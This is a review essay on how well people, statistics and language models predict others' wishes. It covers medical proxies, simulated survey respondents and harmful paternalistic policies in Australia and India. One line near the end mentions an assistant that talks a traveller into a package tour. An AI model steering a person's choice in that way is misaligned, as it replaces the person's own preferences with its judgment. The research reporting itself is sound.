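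Eyal and colleagues tried that kind of question next. Couples predicted each other's opinions and favourite activities, and strangers who had just talked briefly predicted each other's reactions to films, jokes, videos and art. Participants knew more about each other in these experiments, but imagining the other person's perspective again made them slightly less accurate overall.

The last experiment compared imagining with asking in 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Some predictors could use any strategy. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about either all 20 statements or half of them. The partners replied in words,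 so the predictors still had to work out the ratings.

| What the predictor did first | Average error, in scale points | Exactly right, of 20 | Believed exactly right, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.35 | 13.53 |
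| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Asking about everything raised the number of exactly right guesses from 4.9 to 8.6, compared with about 2.9 for random guessing, but had little effect on confidence. Predictors rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and the group averages ranged from 6.65 to 7.55, with no reliable difference between groups. Someone who feels equally sure whether or not they have asked has no reason to think that a question would help.

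The comparison gives asking an advantage, since the predictors who asked had heard an answer to the same statement a few minutes earlier. Those who asked about half of the statements were no more accurate than the control group on the other half. The researchers had picked unrelated statements, so an answer to one revealed little about the rest. Couples who discussed every statement also gave more similar ratings of their own opinions than control couples did, so some of the apparent insight may be agreement that the conversation produced.

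Telling participants to try harder to work out what somebody else thought or felt did not help. The control groups were also trying to work this out, so the experiments don't show that thinking about other people is useless. Eyal and colleagues note that imagining the citizens' view might remind a politician to use what he already knows about them, although it would not make his beliefs more accurate.

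### Relatives who answer for patients

Proxies in hospitals usually know the patient well. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 review of 16 studies, which found that proxies correctly predicted the patient's treatment choices about 68% of the time. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies and 19,526 paired responses to 151 imagined situations. Over 90% of the situations concerned treatment needed to save or prolong the patient's life. One described a patient who had been in a coma for months after a stroke and was unlikely to wake, and asked whether doctors should try to revive the patient if the heart stopped. Patients gave their own answers, and their proxies separately predicted them.

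Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, give an accuracy range of 54% to 68% for such studies and compare it with the 50% that random guessing would achieve. Random guessing is a low baseline when most patients want the same thing, because a proxy who knows nothing about the patient can still do well by giving the most common answer.

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 patients in the emergency department of an American university hospital, along with a companion each patient had chosen as a proxy. None of the patients had come in with a stroke. Patients and proxies separately considered four choices about stroke treatment, each between tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, and one alternative: no treatment, a procedure to remove the clot, a trial that assigned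 treatments at random in equal proportions, or an adaptive trial that assigned more people to whichever treatment was doing better. Overall, proxies agreed with patients 76.5% of the time.

The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each group gives each answer. In the choice between the drug and no treatment, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of proxies chose the drug. If their answers were unrelated, they would still agree in about 95.1% of cases. They actually agreed in 96%, so kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only 0.18.

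| Choice | Patients' most common answer | Share of patients who gave it | Proxies who agreed with their patient | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | Drug | 97.5% | 96% | 0.18 |
| Drug or clot removal | Drug | 90.5% | 87% | 0.07 |
| Drug or ordinary trial | Drug | 78.5% | 74% | 0.11 |
| Drug or adaptive trial | Trial | 58% | 49% | −0.02 |

A rule that gave every patient the most common answer would have predicted patients' answers better than their proxies did in all four cases, averaging 81% correct against 76.5%. The rule has the benefit of hindsight, since someone would have to survey patients to learn which answer was most common, but it uses nothing that a companion knows about the individual. Proxies predicted only one of the five refusals of the drug when the alternative was no treatment, and recognised only two of the nineteen patients who wanted the clot removed.

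Bryant and colleagues warn that kappa understates the agreement in their study. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, chance agreement is so high that a few mistakes reduce kappa almost to zero. They prefer a related statistic that is less sensitive to this, which was 0.96, 0.87 and 0.63 for the first three choices and −0.01 for the adaptive trial. Their preference makes sense if the aim is to learn whether stroke patients will usually get the treatment they would have chosen. But for a patient whose wishes are unusual, the low kappa is more relevant, because it shows how little the proxy's personal knowledge added.

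The pattern was similar among older couples in Switzerland. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) compared what 667 people aged 50 or over believed about their partner's end-of-life wishes with what the partner had reported. Between 35% and 81% of answers were correct, depending on the wish. People were most accurate about whether their partner would forgo life-prolonging treatment if recovery was unlikely, which 94.6% of the sample wanted to do. They were much less accurate where wishes varied more. When asked whether their partner cared about choosing where to die, 42% were wrong even about which way the partner leaned.

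More than 80% of these respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. People who said they knew their partner's treatment wishes very well got about half a question more right, out of three, than people who said they did not. Still, about 42% of the confident respondents were wrong about where their partner wanted to die. Meier and colleagues add that some couples may have filled in the questionnaire together, which would make respondents look better informed than they were.

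### Why earlier conversations help so little

In the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues summarise, proxies were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. Doctors, the most likely alternative, were even less accurate than families. Meier and colleagues cite several later studies that found no gain from discussing treatment, and a few in which planning together made the proxy's predictions more accurate.

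The experiment with couples suggests an explanation. Asking helped only with the statements that the couples discussed. A mother may sincerely tell her son that she never wants to be a burden, but he learns little from this about whether she would accept two weeks on a ventilator with a fair chance of going home. He has to infer that, and the conversation may leave him more confident than he should be. If this explanation is right, a proxy needs answers about the decisions that are likely to come up. Nobody can foresee all of them, which limits how much asking in advance can help.

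### Projection and caution

Proxies who lack information about the other person often rely on their own wishes instead. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) studied this tendency by having participants, called "choice architects", decide which of three options a stranger could choose. Each option combined a payment that day with another six months later, and taking more immediately reduced the total. In one example, the options were nothing now and 15 later, 2 now and 9 later, or 4 now and 2 later. Of the architects, 15% withheld the second option and 31% withheld the third.

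The design rules out some innocent explanations for removing an option. Architects didn't have to remove an option to express an opinion, because they could write the stranger a message or mark the option as inadvisable. Removing it also couldn't save the stranger from temptation, because the stranger ranked all three options without knowing which were available, then received the highest-ranked one that was. Most architects who imposed restrictions believed they were helping.

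Architects who were more patient with their own money imposed more patience on others. They behaved as if they wanted other people to live up to the architects' own ideals. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels contrast this with another way of reasoning from oneself to others, in which someone who regrets his own impatience might remove the option he wishes he could resist. If the architects had reasoned that way, those who chose impatiently for themselves would have restricted others most.

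The architects also misjudged what others would choose. They tended to assume that strangers would choose much as they would themselves. Patient architects imposed stricter limits, yet they expected those limits to affect about as many people as impatient architects expected theirs to. So they were wrong about how much they were interfering, and the interference would hide the mistake from them, because strangers who wanted an unavailable option couldn't show it by choosing that option.

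Information about the stranger changed how architects behaved. They imposed much more patience on people who described themselves as impatient and unhappy about it than on people who were content to be impatient. In effect, they accepted some correction about the stranger's aims, but they still would not tolerate very impatient choices.

The experiment doesn't establish that the restrictions did harm, because the sums were small and someone who gives up 13 later to get 4 now may well be making a mistake. But the same tendency appeared in opinions about real policies. People who drank less were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction, where the tax would cost them nothing.

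Projection is sometimes a reasonable way to guess. Eyal and colleagues describe an earlier study in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming they agreed completely. In their own experiments, participants told to rely on their own view projected more but were not significantly less accurate. Spouses tend to have similar opinions, so one's own opinion is decent evidence of the other's. A donor's opinion is weaker evidence of what a household in another country wants.

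Proxies can also predict a person's wishes correctly and then decide not to follow them. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020), in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, gave 12 English couples, aged 59 to 81, a choice about a burdensome treatment for an illness that would otherwise kill them. The chance that it would restore their health varied from 90% to 10%. Depending on the scenario, failure meant death, being confined to bed or losing awareness. Each person chose once for themselves and once for their partner.

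On average, people accepted treatment for their partner at a chance of success about nine percentage points lower than they required for themselves. In interviews, they overwhelmingly said they had meant to follow their partner's wishes and had turned to other considerations when unsure what those wishes were. Their choices were further from what their partner wanted when failure meant living on in a poor condition than when it meant death. The sample was tiny, and Batteux and colleagues excluded one couple with unusual preferences, though they say the exclusion did not change the direction of the results. They also cite earlier experiments in which people chose more cautiously for someone else even though they predicted that the other person shared their preferences.

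Proxies in the stroke study were cautious in a different way. In 34 of their 52 disagreements over the ordinary trial, the patient wanted to take part and the proxy refused. One possible reason is that a daughter who enrols her father in an experiment, or lets him die, may blame herself afterwards in a way that he would not. If so, telling proxies exactly what the patient wants would remove only part of the error.

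### The limits of hypothetical scenarios

Nearly all of this medical evidence comes from people who imagined an illness. The researchers judged the proxy's answer by whether it matched the patient's, but the patient was also guessing. A man of 46 (the average age in the stroke study) who declines treatment because he would hate to be confined to bed may feel differently once he is bedridden. Studies of imagined illness can't measure how often this happens.

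Proxies may also be less accurate in real decisions than in these studies, or more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that the published figures are too favourable, because a frightened or grieving relative may find it harder to follow the medical facts. But a proxy at the bedside can talk to doctors and the rest of the family, which participants in these studies couldn't do. The stroke study also didn't let patients say they were undecided, so some of the answers that proxies failed to predict may have been close to arbitrary.

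This last problem affects how to read the 68% figure. If patients would change a tenth of their answers by the following month, even an ideal proxy could not match them all, and some of the 32% disagreement would come from the patients' inconsistency. Researchers would need to ask the patients the same questions again to separate this inconsistency from the proxies' errors. Earp and colleagues suggest a better test: find people who are about to lose the capacity to decide, predict their choices from earlier information, and compare the predictions with what they say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. Even this test would measure only agreement with stated preferences, not whether patients who got what they had asked for were better off.

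### Predicting a patient's choice from data

If the most common answer predicts a patient's wishes as well as a relative does, a computer could make the prediction. Shalowitz and colleagues proposed such a program, which researchers now call a patient preference predictor. A doctor would enter the patient's condition and characteristics, and the program would report what similar people say they want. It would use only characteristics that surveys had linked to different preferences. Their example is a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease who catches pneumonia. If 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics in that condition, this would be strong evidence that he would too.

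They had no such detailed data, so they tested a crude version based on surveys of Americans in general. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would not want it otherwise. The rule did not use age, religion or any other information about the individual. Where a scenario described the prognosis only in words, the rule predicted acceptance if the description was hopeful and refusal if it was not.

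The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and proxies were right in 78.4% in the same scenarios. (Both figures exceed 68% probably because these scenarios were easier, with familiar situations such as a coma.) Because the rule treats everyone alike, it is wrong about everyone who disagrees with the majority. In one survey of 1,311 adults, 75% would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so the rule would be wrong about the other quarter. Proxies could in principle recognise such people, but they evidently missed enough of them, or misjudged enough of the majority, to do no better than the rule overall.

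Critics objected that predicting a patient's preferences from group statistics would not respect the patient as an individual, even if the predictions were accurate. To meet this objection, Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version, a general language model trained further on material written by or about the patient. They have not finished building one, but they cite a prototype by other researchers that used somewhat different methods and predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy.

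The prototype's developers described it as performing as well as or better than typical estimates for human proxies. That comparison is weak because the estimates come from other studies with different questions. Proxies scored 78% on the easier scenarios and 49% on the adaptive stroke trial, so the prototype's 70.6% could be good or bad depending on how hard its questions were. A fairer test would compare the model with relatives, and with the most common answer, on the same patients and choices.

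Some critics doubt that a language model can guess what someone wants. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the model's answer, and it may contradict itself. Others say that respecting someone's autonomy requires understanding the reasons behind their preferences, which they think a statistical model can't do. Earp and colleagues accept that the technical problems are real but reply that people are sensitive to wording too, and that only experiments can settle how people and models compare. They add that a relative's guess is just as hard to check as a model's.

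This reply is fair, but it doesn't settle how much a personal record can add in the cases that matter most. The family could read the record themselves if the patient wrote clearly about the treatment being considered. But if she wrote only about her garden and her politics, the model has to infer her medical wishes from indirect evidence, much as the son did from his mother's remark about being a burden. A model might find real patterns in such evidence that a relative would miss, but nobody has yet shown that it does so for individual patients with unusual wishes.

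Ballantyne and Style, whom Earp and colleagues cite, suggest using the model to draft an advance directive while the person can still read and edit it. This avoids much of the difficulty because the person can discuss the model's guess and correct it.

Relatives seem willing to use a predictor if it improves accuracy. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult, and 21 supported the idea on that condition. One woman called the predictor a road map to start from. The other five would not have used one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, without trying to predict what the patient would choose. Some participants feared that hospitals would use predictions to refuse expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities.

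They also thought that they, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision was made, including whether to consult a predictor. Howard and colleagues say that patients disagree. This was a small group recruited by doctors, so we can't tell how common the view is. But where people hold it, even an accurate prediction of the patient's wishes might not decide the treatment. Relatives bear a heavy burden. One study that Howard and colleagues cite found symptoms associated with post-traumatic stress in a third of those who decided for patients in intensive care, and in nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions. A predictor might relieve some of this burden by giving relatives evidence to rely on, though nobody had tested that when Howard and colleagues wrote.

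### Simulated survey respondents

Governments and charities more often need to know what a whole population wants. Some pollsters have begun to ask a language model how people would answer instead of asking them. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) tests this method on nearly 300 questions from three surveys of American adults. The researchers used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 and detailed profile information to simulate respondents, then compared the simulated answers with those real people gave at about the same time.

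The simulated and real percentages differed by 12 points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of the questions. The errors were large on current events. Among simulated respondents, 46% approved of President Trump's performance and only 3% had heard a lot about data centres, compared with 34% and 25% of real respondents. The simulation also greatly overstated how much people know. Nearly all simulated respondents knew what the First Amendment protects, compared with 52% of real ones, and real respondents chose "not sure" about four times as often.

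The simulated public closely matched real people on whether abortion should be legal in all or most cases (62% against 60%), but it did much worse on the strength of opinion. Among real respondents, 23% wanted abortion to be legal in all cases and 11% wanted it to be illegal in all cases, compared with 13% and 0% of simulated respondents. Nearly half of all the questions had at least one answer that no simulated respondent chose.

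Like the proxies for stroke patients, the model captured the common answer but missed the people who differed. The error was worse within groups. The model estimated that 97% of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, when the true figure was 43%. It estimated that 86% of Democrats and Democratic leaners would say billionaires are bad for the country, when the true figure was 45%. An official who relied on such results would think a divided group was nearly unanimous and see no reason to ask its members.

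No single adjustment would correct the results, because the models erred in different directions. On a subset of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 simulated a public with more extreme opinions than the real one, while Claude Opus 4.6 simulated one that was too moderate. Newer models or better methods may reduce these errors, since Pew Research Center ran Opus at a low reasoning setting and describes the field as fast-moving. To check, a decision-maker would need to compare the simulated answers with real ones from the same population, on questions recent enough that the model could not have learned the results.

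## Cases in which decisions made for people's good harmed them

When a government acts on a wrong guess about what people want, they have to live with the result, whereas a wrong guess about a partner's wishes in an experiment harms nobody. It can be hard to tell whether a government's decision harmed people, because nobody can observe how they would have fared without it. The most informative cases are therefore those in which a decision applied to some people but not to others like them, or applied to the others only later.

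### Income management in Australia's Northern Territory

In 2007, Australia's federal government took control of how Aboriginal people in remote parts of the Northern Territory spent their welfare payments. An independent board had reported that April on the sexual abuse of children in Aboriginal communities. On 21 June, while the Territory's government was still considering its response, the federal government announced emergency measures, including extra police, health checks for children, and bans on alcohol and pornography.

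The central measure was income management. Centrelink, the welfare agency, still paid half of each person's benefits in the usual way but kept the other half in a separate account. People could use this half for food, housing, bills and clothing, but could not withdraw it as cash or spend it on alcohol, tobacco, gambling or pornography.

The government judged that parents were spending money on drink, drugs and gambling instead of on their children. *Unintended Consequences of Welfare Reform* (Doyle, Schurer and Silburn, 2020) quotes the responsible minister, who wanted to "stem the flow of cash going towards substance abuse and gambling". Under Gerald Dworkin's strict definition, a rule that restricts parents for their children's sake is not paternalism. But this rule also covered old-age pensioners and everybody else on benefits in 73 communities and ten town camps, whether or not they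 had children or a drinking problem.

The government did not ask residents whether they wanted the welfare quarantining scheme. Cobb-Clark, Kettlewell and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Quarantining Welfare on School Attendance in Indigenous Communities*, write that it was introduced without substantive community input. Consultation lasted a median of 46 days before the scheme began in a community, but the scheme was compulsory, so residents could not refuse it during that time. The government also suspended part of the Racial Discrimination Act, so residents could not challenge the law as racially discriminatory. Of the 21,763 people who ever came under the scheme, 649 got an exemption, mostly because they had moved away permanently or had little connection to the community.

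The government could have learned which households its rule might help by asking people what they bought. Suppose a household receives 210 Australian dollars a week in benefits and spends 130 of it on essentials. The rule requires it to spend at least 105 on essentials (or save the money), so nothing changes. If the household spends only 80 on essentials, it has to shift 25 dollars to essentials or savings. The rule can therefore improve children's diets only in households like the second.

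Those households were probably a minority. In a survey from 2003–04, households in the Territory that had low incomes or depended on welfare spent an average of more than 60% of their income on essentials. Cobb-Clark and colleagues estimate that between 13% and 20% of similar households spent less than half. These figures are rough because the survey left out very remote communities, where most of the affected people lived.

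Some residents had already chosen a milder version. Ten community stores offered a voluntary Food Card that people could use only for nutritious items. Anyone there who wanted help keeping money for food could get it without a new law. Compulsion added control over people who had not asked for help, some of whom may have needed it most.

### Lighter babies and emptier classrooms

Income management reached different communities at different times between September 2007 and October 2008. The order depended on practical matters, such as whether the local store qualified for a licence and whether Centrelink had staff available, and had little to do with babies' health or school attendance. Researchers could therefore compare communities that already had the scheme with similar ones still waiting for it.

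Doyle and colleagues estimated the scheme's effect on birth weight. They expected babies to be heavier if their mothers ate better, as happened when the United States introduced food stamps. They counted a baby as exposed if the scheme had reached the mother's community before the last three months of pregnancy. Their main comparison covers 1,083 babies conceived between January 2007 and April 2008, and they added babies conceived in the previous year to estimate the effects of other factors more precisely.

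| What the comparison adjusts for | Difference in average birth weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −10 g | 33 g |
| Year, season, rainfall, the baby's sex, the mother's age and whether it was her first pregnancy | −117 g | 45 g |
| The same, plus lasting differences between communities | −130 g | 54 g |
| The same, plus whether the baby was premature | −95 g | 50 g |

Doyle and colleagues prefer the estimate in the last row. Its plausible range runs from a fall of about 193 grams to a rise of 3, so this estimate alone does not quite rule out chance. The unadjusted difference is tiny, so the result depends on the adjustments. There are good reasons to adjust, since babies in the region tend to be lighter in the wet season and the scheme started in different seasons in different places. The adjustment for prematurity is more debatable. If the scheme itself caused some early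 births, removing their effect would make the harm look smaller than it was.

Other checks mostly support the finding. Changing the method or the sample gave falls in birth weight of 60 to 200 grams. When Doyle and colleagues pretended the scheme had begun one, two or three years earlier, they got falls of 16 to 39 grams, which chance could easily explain. The published version of *Unintended consequences of welfare reform* reports a fall of 85 grams and a rise of 3 percentage points in the share of babies with low birth weight. Before the scheme, about 14% of babies in these communities had low birth weight, twice the share in the rest of the Territory.

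In the working paper, the losses were largest among the lightest babies, for whom a loss of 85 grams matters more than it does for heavy babies. For comparison, Doyle and colleagues cite a study finding that a Dutch famine in the 1940s reduced birth weight by around 150 grams. Trials that gave pregnant women extra food raised birth weight by about 125 grams on average. One of the researchers told SBS, an Australian broadcaster, that they had expected a benefit or, at worst, no effect.

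Cobb-Clark and colleagues used the same staggered introduction to study school attendance, with daily records for 9,162 pupils. Before income management, about 63% of pupils were at school on a given day. Attendance fell after it began, and was 4.1 percentage points lower by the third month. Over the first five months, the fall averaged 3 points, or about two and a half extra days of absence per pupil. Attendance then returned to its earlier level but did not rise above it.

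Pupils who normally attended well were still missing more school after five months. The policy was meant to deal with neglectful parents, but these pupils probably came from families that were already getting their children to school.

Attendance had also slipped a little in the months before the scheme began, and measuring from this lower starting point would reduce the estimated fall by about one percentage point. There was confusion at the time about whether schools would pass attendance records to Centrelink, and some commentators think that Aboriginal families stay away from school to assert themselves against punitive policies. If so, some of the absences were a protest by people whom nobody had consulted.

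### Would asking have prevented the harm?

Doyle and colleagues looked for changes in which women had babies, in smoking and drinking during pregnancy, and in medical care, and found none that could explain the lower birth weights. They think the most likely causes are that families lost access to money and that the new rules put mothers under stress.

People had to meet a case officer and agree on a plan before they could spend the half of their benefits that Centrelink was holding. In late November 2007, two months after the scheme began, about half of the held money had no plan, and a year into the scheme about a fifth still had none. Anyone who did not contact a case officer for 13 weeks lost access to the other half of their benefits too, which happened to 1,833 people. Using a conservative estimate of 210 dollars a week in benefits, Doyle and colleagues calculate that each of them had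 by then gone without at least 1,365 dollars, even if Centrelink later paid it back.

The instructions were complicated, and most recipients spoke English as a second or third language. Some parents took their children out of school and travelled to a regional town to sort out their payments. For most of the first year, people who wanted to use the money in a larger town had to get store cards from Centrelink in advance. Families in these communities travel often and pool their money, and both became harder.

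An official who had talked to a few dozen recipients would probably have heard about these problems. People could have said how they got to town, which language they wanted the letters in, and who shared money with whom. In September 2008, after the scheme had reached nearly every community, Centrelink introduced a debit card that worked at any participating store. Recipients regarded it as a substantial improvement.

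The government could also have discovered the blocked payments without asking anybody, by trying the scheme in one community first and monitoring the accounts. Officials would have seen that people were not spending the money, though they might have needed to ask them why. This part of the harm is therefore evidence against haste as much as against paternalism.

Sven Silburn, one of the researchers, suggested another possible cause in comments published by the University of Sydney (2017), which was people's resentment of a scheme they had been forced to join. If that was the main cause, consulting residents about the details would not have prevented the harm. The government would have had to let them refuse to join, which it was determined not to do.

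The government's reason for not asking had some merit. A man who spends his family's grocery money on alcohol will naturally object to a rule that stops him, and his objection is little evidence of whether the rule would be good for his children. His wife might want the rule. The government hoped, among other things, to protect women and old people from relatives who pressed them for cash, known in the Territory as "humbugging". A single question to "the community" would have hidden this kind of disagreement, but that was a reason to ask the wives and grandmothers separately rather than to skip asking altogether.

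The limited evidence suggests that the scheme did not protect them. Cobb-Clark and colleagues looked at 30 families who entered income management during a national survey of Indigenous children. The share who reported humbugging rose by 29 percentage points, and the share whose children were upset by or involved in family arguments rose by 20. The sample is very small, so these figures could be far off, but both increases are the opposite of what the government expected.

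### A housing lottery in Ahmedabad

In the Australian case, the decider imposed a rule on people who had not asked for it. In Ahmedabad, a city in western India, the women affected had wanted the programme, and their own trade union ran it. *Moving to Opportunity or Isolation?* (Barnhardt, Field and Pande, 2016) reports what happened to them.

The Self Employed Women's Association is a union for poor women who work outside regular employment. It campaigned for subsidised housing for members who rolled beedis, a kind of cheap cigarette, at home for piece rates. Its officers wanted to lower the women's rent and give them a secure home, because they believed frequent moves made children drop out of school. They also wanted women to own houses in their own names.

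In 1987, all 497 women who qualified entered a lottery for houses. The union's second-in-command drew 110 names from a bowl at a public gathering. The city's development authority then needed land, and the houses took six years to build. The authority put them on empty government land 7.5 miles from the centre, though the women had been living an average of 2.3 miles from it. A winner paid 900 rupees down and 124 rupees a month, and the monthly payment was less than half the average rent that losers reported.

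All 110 winners made the down payment, but about a third never moved in. Another third moved in and later left. By 2007, fourteen years after the houses were ready, only 34% of the winners still lived there.

Because names came out of the bowl at random, any large difference between winners and losers in 2007 is probably an effect of winning. Barnhardt and colleagues surveyed 443 of the 497 women, or a relative if the woman had died or was too ill.

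| In 2007 | Lottery losers | Difference for winners |
|---|---|---|
| Home has durable walls | 8% | 15 points higher |
| Home has a private toilet | 80% | 12 points higher |
| Monthly household income | 4,205 rupees | 293 rupees lower (could be chance) |
| Children's years of schooling | 7.5 | 0.5 lower (could be chance) |
| Has someone to borrow from or lend to | 93% | 9 points lower |
| Help received from friends and family after a disaster | 71 rupees | 71 rupees lower |
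| Distance from an adult child's home | 0.7 miles | about 0.7 miles farther |
| Neighbours have recently solved a problem together | 19% | 19 points higher |

Winners had better houses, but they had no more income, were no healthier, and their children got no more schooling. They had also lost some of the people they relied on. In the slums, a woman could borrow kerosene or rice for a day from someone she had known for twenty years. In the six years before the survey, the city went through an earthquake, riots and an epidemic. Losers got a little help from friends and relatives after such events, while winners reported none.

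These averages include the women who never moved, so the effects on those who moved were probably larger. Some effects were good. Winners' neighbours cooperated more, perhaps because they were isolated together.

Three quarters of the winners who left and gave a reason mentioned some form of isolation. One woman's husband kept his job in the old neighbourhood, cycled an hour to reach it, and sometimes fell ill from exhaustion. Another family left after their son had a dangerous fever and they couldn't find a proper doctor nearby.

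Some of this is hard to call harm. Nobody forced the women to move, and many of those who left recovered some of their houses' value by illegally renting them out or selling them. Barnhardt and colleagues suggest that average health and schooling showed no damage because the families who would have suffered left fairly quickly. People under income management in Australia had almost no way out, but in Ahmedabad the freedom to leave limited the damage even though the planners had misjudged what the women needed. It could not fully undo the damage, since a woman who came back after several years might find that her old neighbours had moved or made other arrangements.

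### Asking before anyone knows the location

The women did want better housing, and the union knew it. But when they entered the lottery, the women did not know where the houses would be. Barnhardt and colleagues conclude that winners stayed away or left because the place differed so much from what they had expected. The main predictor of whether winners moved in was how far they lived from the new colony.

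Someone who had asked more specific questions could have learned that location mattered. When Barnhardt and colleagues asked the women in 2007 why they had chosen the homes they lived in at the time of the lottery, 30% said to be near family or friends, and only 3% named price as the main factor. The planners offered lower rent farther from friends, a trade few of these women had made when they last had the choice. This evidence is imperfect because the women were recalling a decision from more than twenty years earlier, and some who had later lost touch with friends may have remembered them as more important to the decision than they were.

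The best time to ask would have been after the authority had found the land and before it started building. It could have told the winners the location and asked whether they would live there. If a third had said no, it could have built fewer houses or looked for another site. The union's original question was sincere, but people who said yes to "a cheaper house" in 1987 had not agreed to the particular house they were offered in 1993.

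Even this second question would have missed a lot. All the winners signed the lease, and signing cost them little, so they could easily have said yes. A third of the winners then lived in the colony and changed their minds. Before moving, they might have truthfully told a surveyor that they meant to stay. A woman can estimate how long the bus takes, but she will find it harder to foresee how often she will need to borrow rice from a neighbour. She can learn some of what she needs to know only by living there, so the question of where to live has to stay open after the move.

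The contract made it hard for winners to leave. They were to become owners after 20 years only if all 110 of them stayed and paid every month. If a child's illness made one family leave or miss a payment, everybody could lose the chance of ownership. In the end, nobody got a title. The 110 women probably would not have called this a good condition if the union had gone through it with them, though they might have accepted it to get a subsidised house.

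An American experiment called Moving to Opportunity gives some reason for caution about the whole verdict. It offered poor families, by lottery, the chance to live in better neighbourhoods. After 10 to 15 years, winners had much the same work and earnings as losers, though adults were in better health. Later research found that children who had moved before the age of 13 gained economically in the long run. A parent who decides by her own daily life may not count a benefit that shows up when her child is 25. Barnhardt and colleagues found no sign of such a benefit in Ahmedabad, where the children of winners and losers had similar schooling, but their survey did not follow the youngest children into working life.

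### When people praise what did not help them

People who were harmed by a programme may still say it helped them, so deciders cannot rely on asking them afterwards. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, a crime prevention programme for American boys, is a well-known example. It was a randomised trial, so researchers could compare the boys who took part with similar boys who did not. In later follow-ups, the participants had fared worse on several outcomes, yet many of them said the programme had helped them.

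The men who were grateful for the programme may well have been sincere. A man who took part as a boy can't know how his life would have turned out without it. If a kind adult paid attention to him and he now has a job and a family, he will reasonably think the attention helped. A man in the comparison group who did as well or better has no reason to think about the programme. Only someone who can compare the two groups can tell that the first man's gratitude is not evidence of a benefit.

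The measured harm also depends on when researchers look. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, looked again at deaths among the participants 72 years after the intervention. By that age most men have died whichever group they were in, so a difference in how many died young could easily disappear from the total. An early death is still a loss to the man and his family.

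The other two cases are milder versions of the same problem. In interviews, winners in Ahmedabad consistently praised the new colony for giving them security, but the records contain little evidence of it. People were occupying two thirds of the houses illegally, and only 11 winners lived in their house and paid regularly, as the lease required. Most of the rest had no firmer right to stay than someone in a slum. The winners may have been praising how the lease was supposed to work, or how safe it felt to live in a solid house that no landlord wanted back.

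In Australia, two government reports on income management were fairly positive. One concluded that people were spending more on essentials. The other said that people had disliked the scheme at first but that many, especially women, now saw it as beneficial. Some Aboriginal people told evaluators that they ate better, saved more and had less trouble with humbugging, while others called the scheme patronising and dehumanising. Doyle and colleagues point out that the reports relied on small, non-random samples and had no data from before the scheme began.

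Birth weights and attendance records don't have those weaknesses, but they don't prove the satisfied women wrong. A grandmother whose nephews stopped asking her for cash may have been better off, even while a pregnant woman nearby couldn't get at her money. The reports also came after the debit card had fixed some of the worst problems, and most of the harm the researchers measured happened before that. But the reports can't support the claim that the scheme was good for children on the whole, because testing that claim required measurements such as the babies' weights.

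People's opinions were good evidence about why winners left the colony and what was wrong with the store cards, because they had experienced these things directly. Their opinions were less reliable about what a programme had caused, because judging that requires a comparison they had no way of making. So a decider can usually trust a complaint that the office is four hours away more than a general verdict on the scheme, whether that it has done good or that it has done harm.

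### Rules that people came to accept

Defenders of paternalism can cite examples too, most obviously seat-belt laws. Many drivers resented these laws, but belts save lives, and in most countries people now wear them out of habit. If a government had waited for drivers to agree, some of them would have died as a result.

The government's guess about what would benefit people was much safer for seat belts than for income management. Engineers can measure what a belt does in a crash without knowing the driver's family. Nearly everyone wants to survive, and wearing a belt takes a few seconds and causes some discomfort. The rule also affects every driver in much the same way, whereas income management affected each household differently, depending on what it already bought, who shared its money and how far away the office was. Residents knew nearly all of these details, but officials knew few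 of them.

Later support for a rule is weaker evidence than it looks, because people often get used to a rule, or grow up under it, and then approve of it. The traveller whom an assistant talks into a package tour is also sincerely delighted afterwards. Seat-belt laws are justified because fewer people die, and drivers' later approval adds only a little to that. If approval were enough, the Australian reports would have settled the matter in the scheme's favour.

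### How cases like these get chosen

People tell stories about decisions that went wrong in a striking way. Hardly anybody writes about a ministry that consults nobody and gets things roughly right, because there are no lighter babies or half-empty housing colony to report. If writers are ten times as likely to describe a harmful decision as a harmless one, harmful decisions will make up half of all the stories even when they are only one in eleven of the decisions. Collecting more stories of the same kind does not correct this bias.

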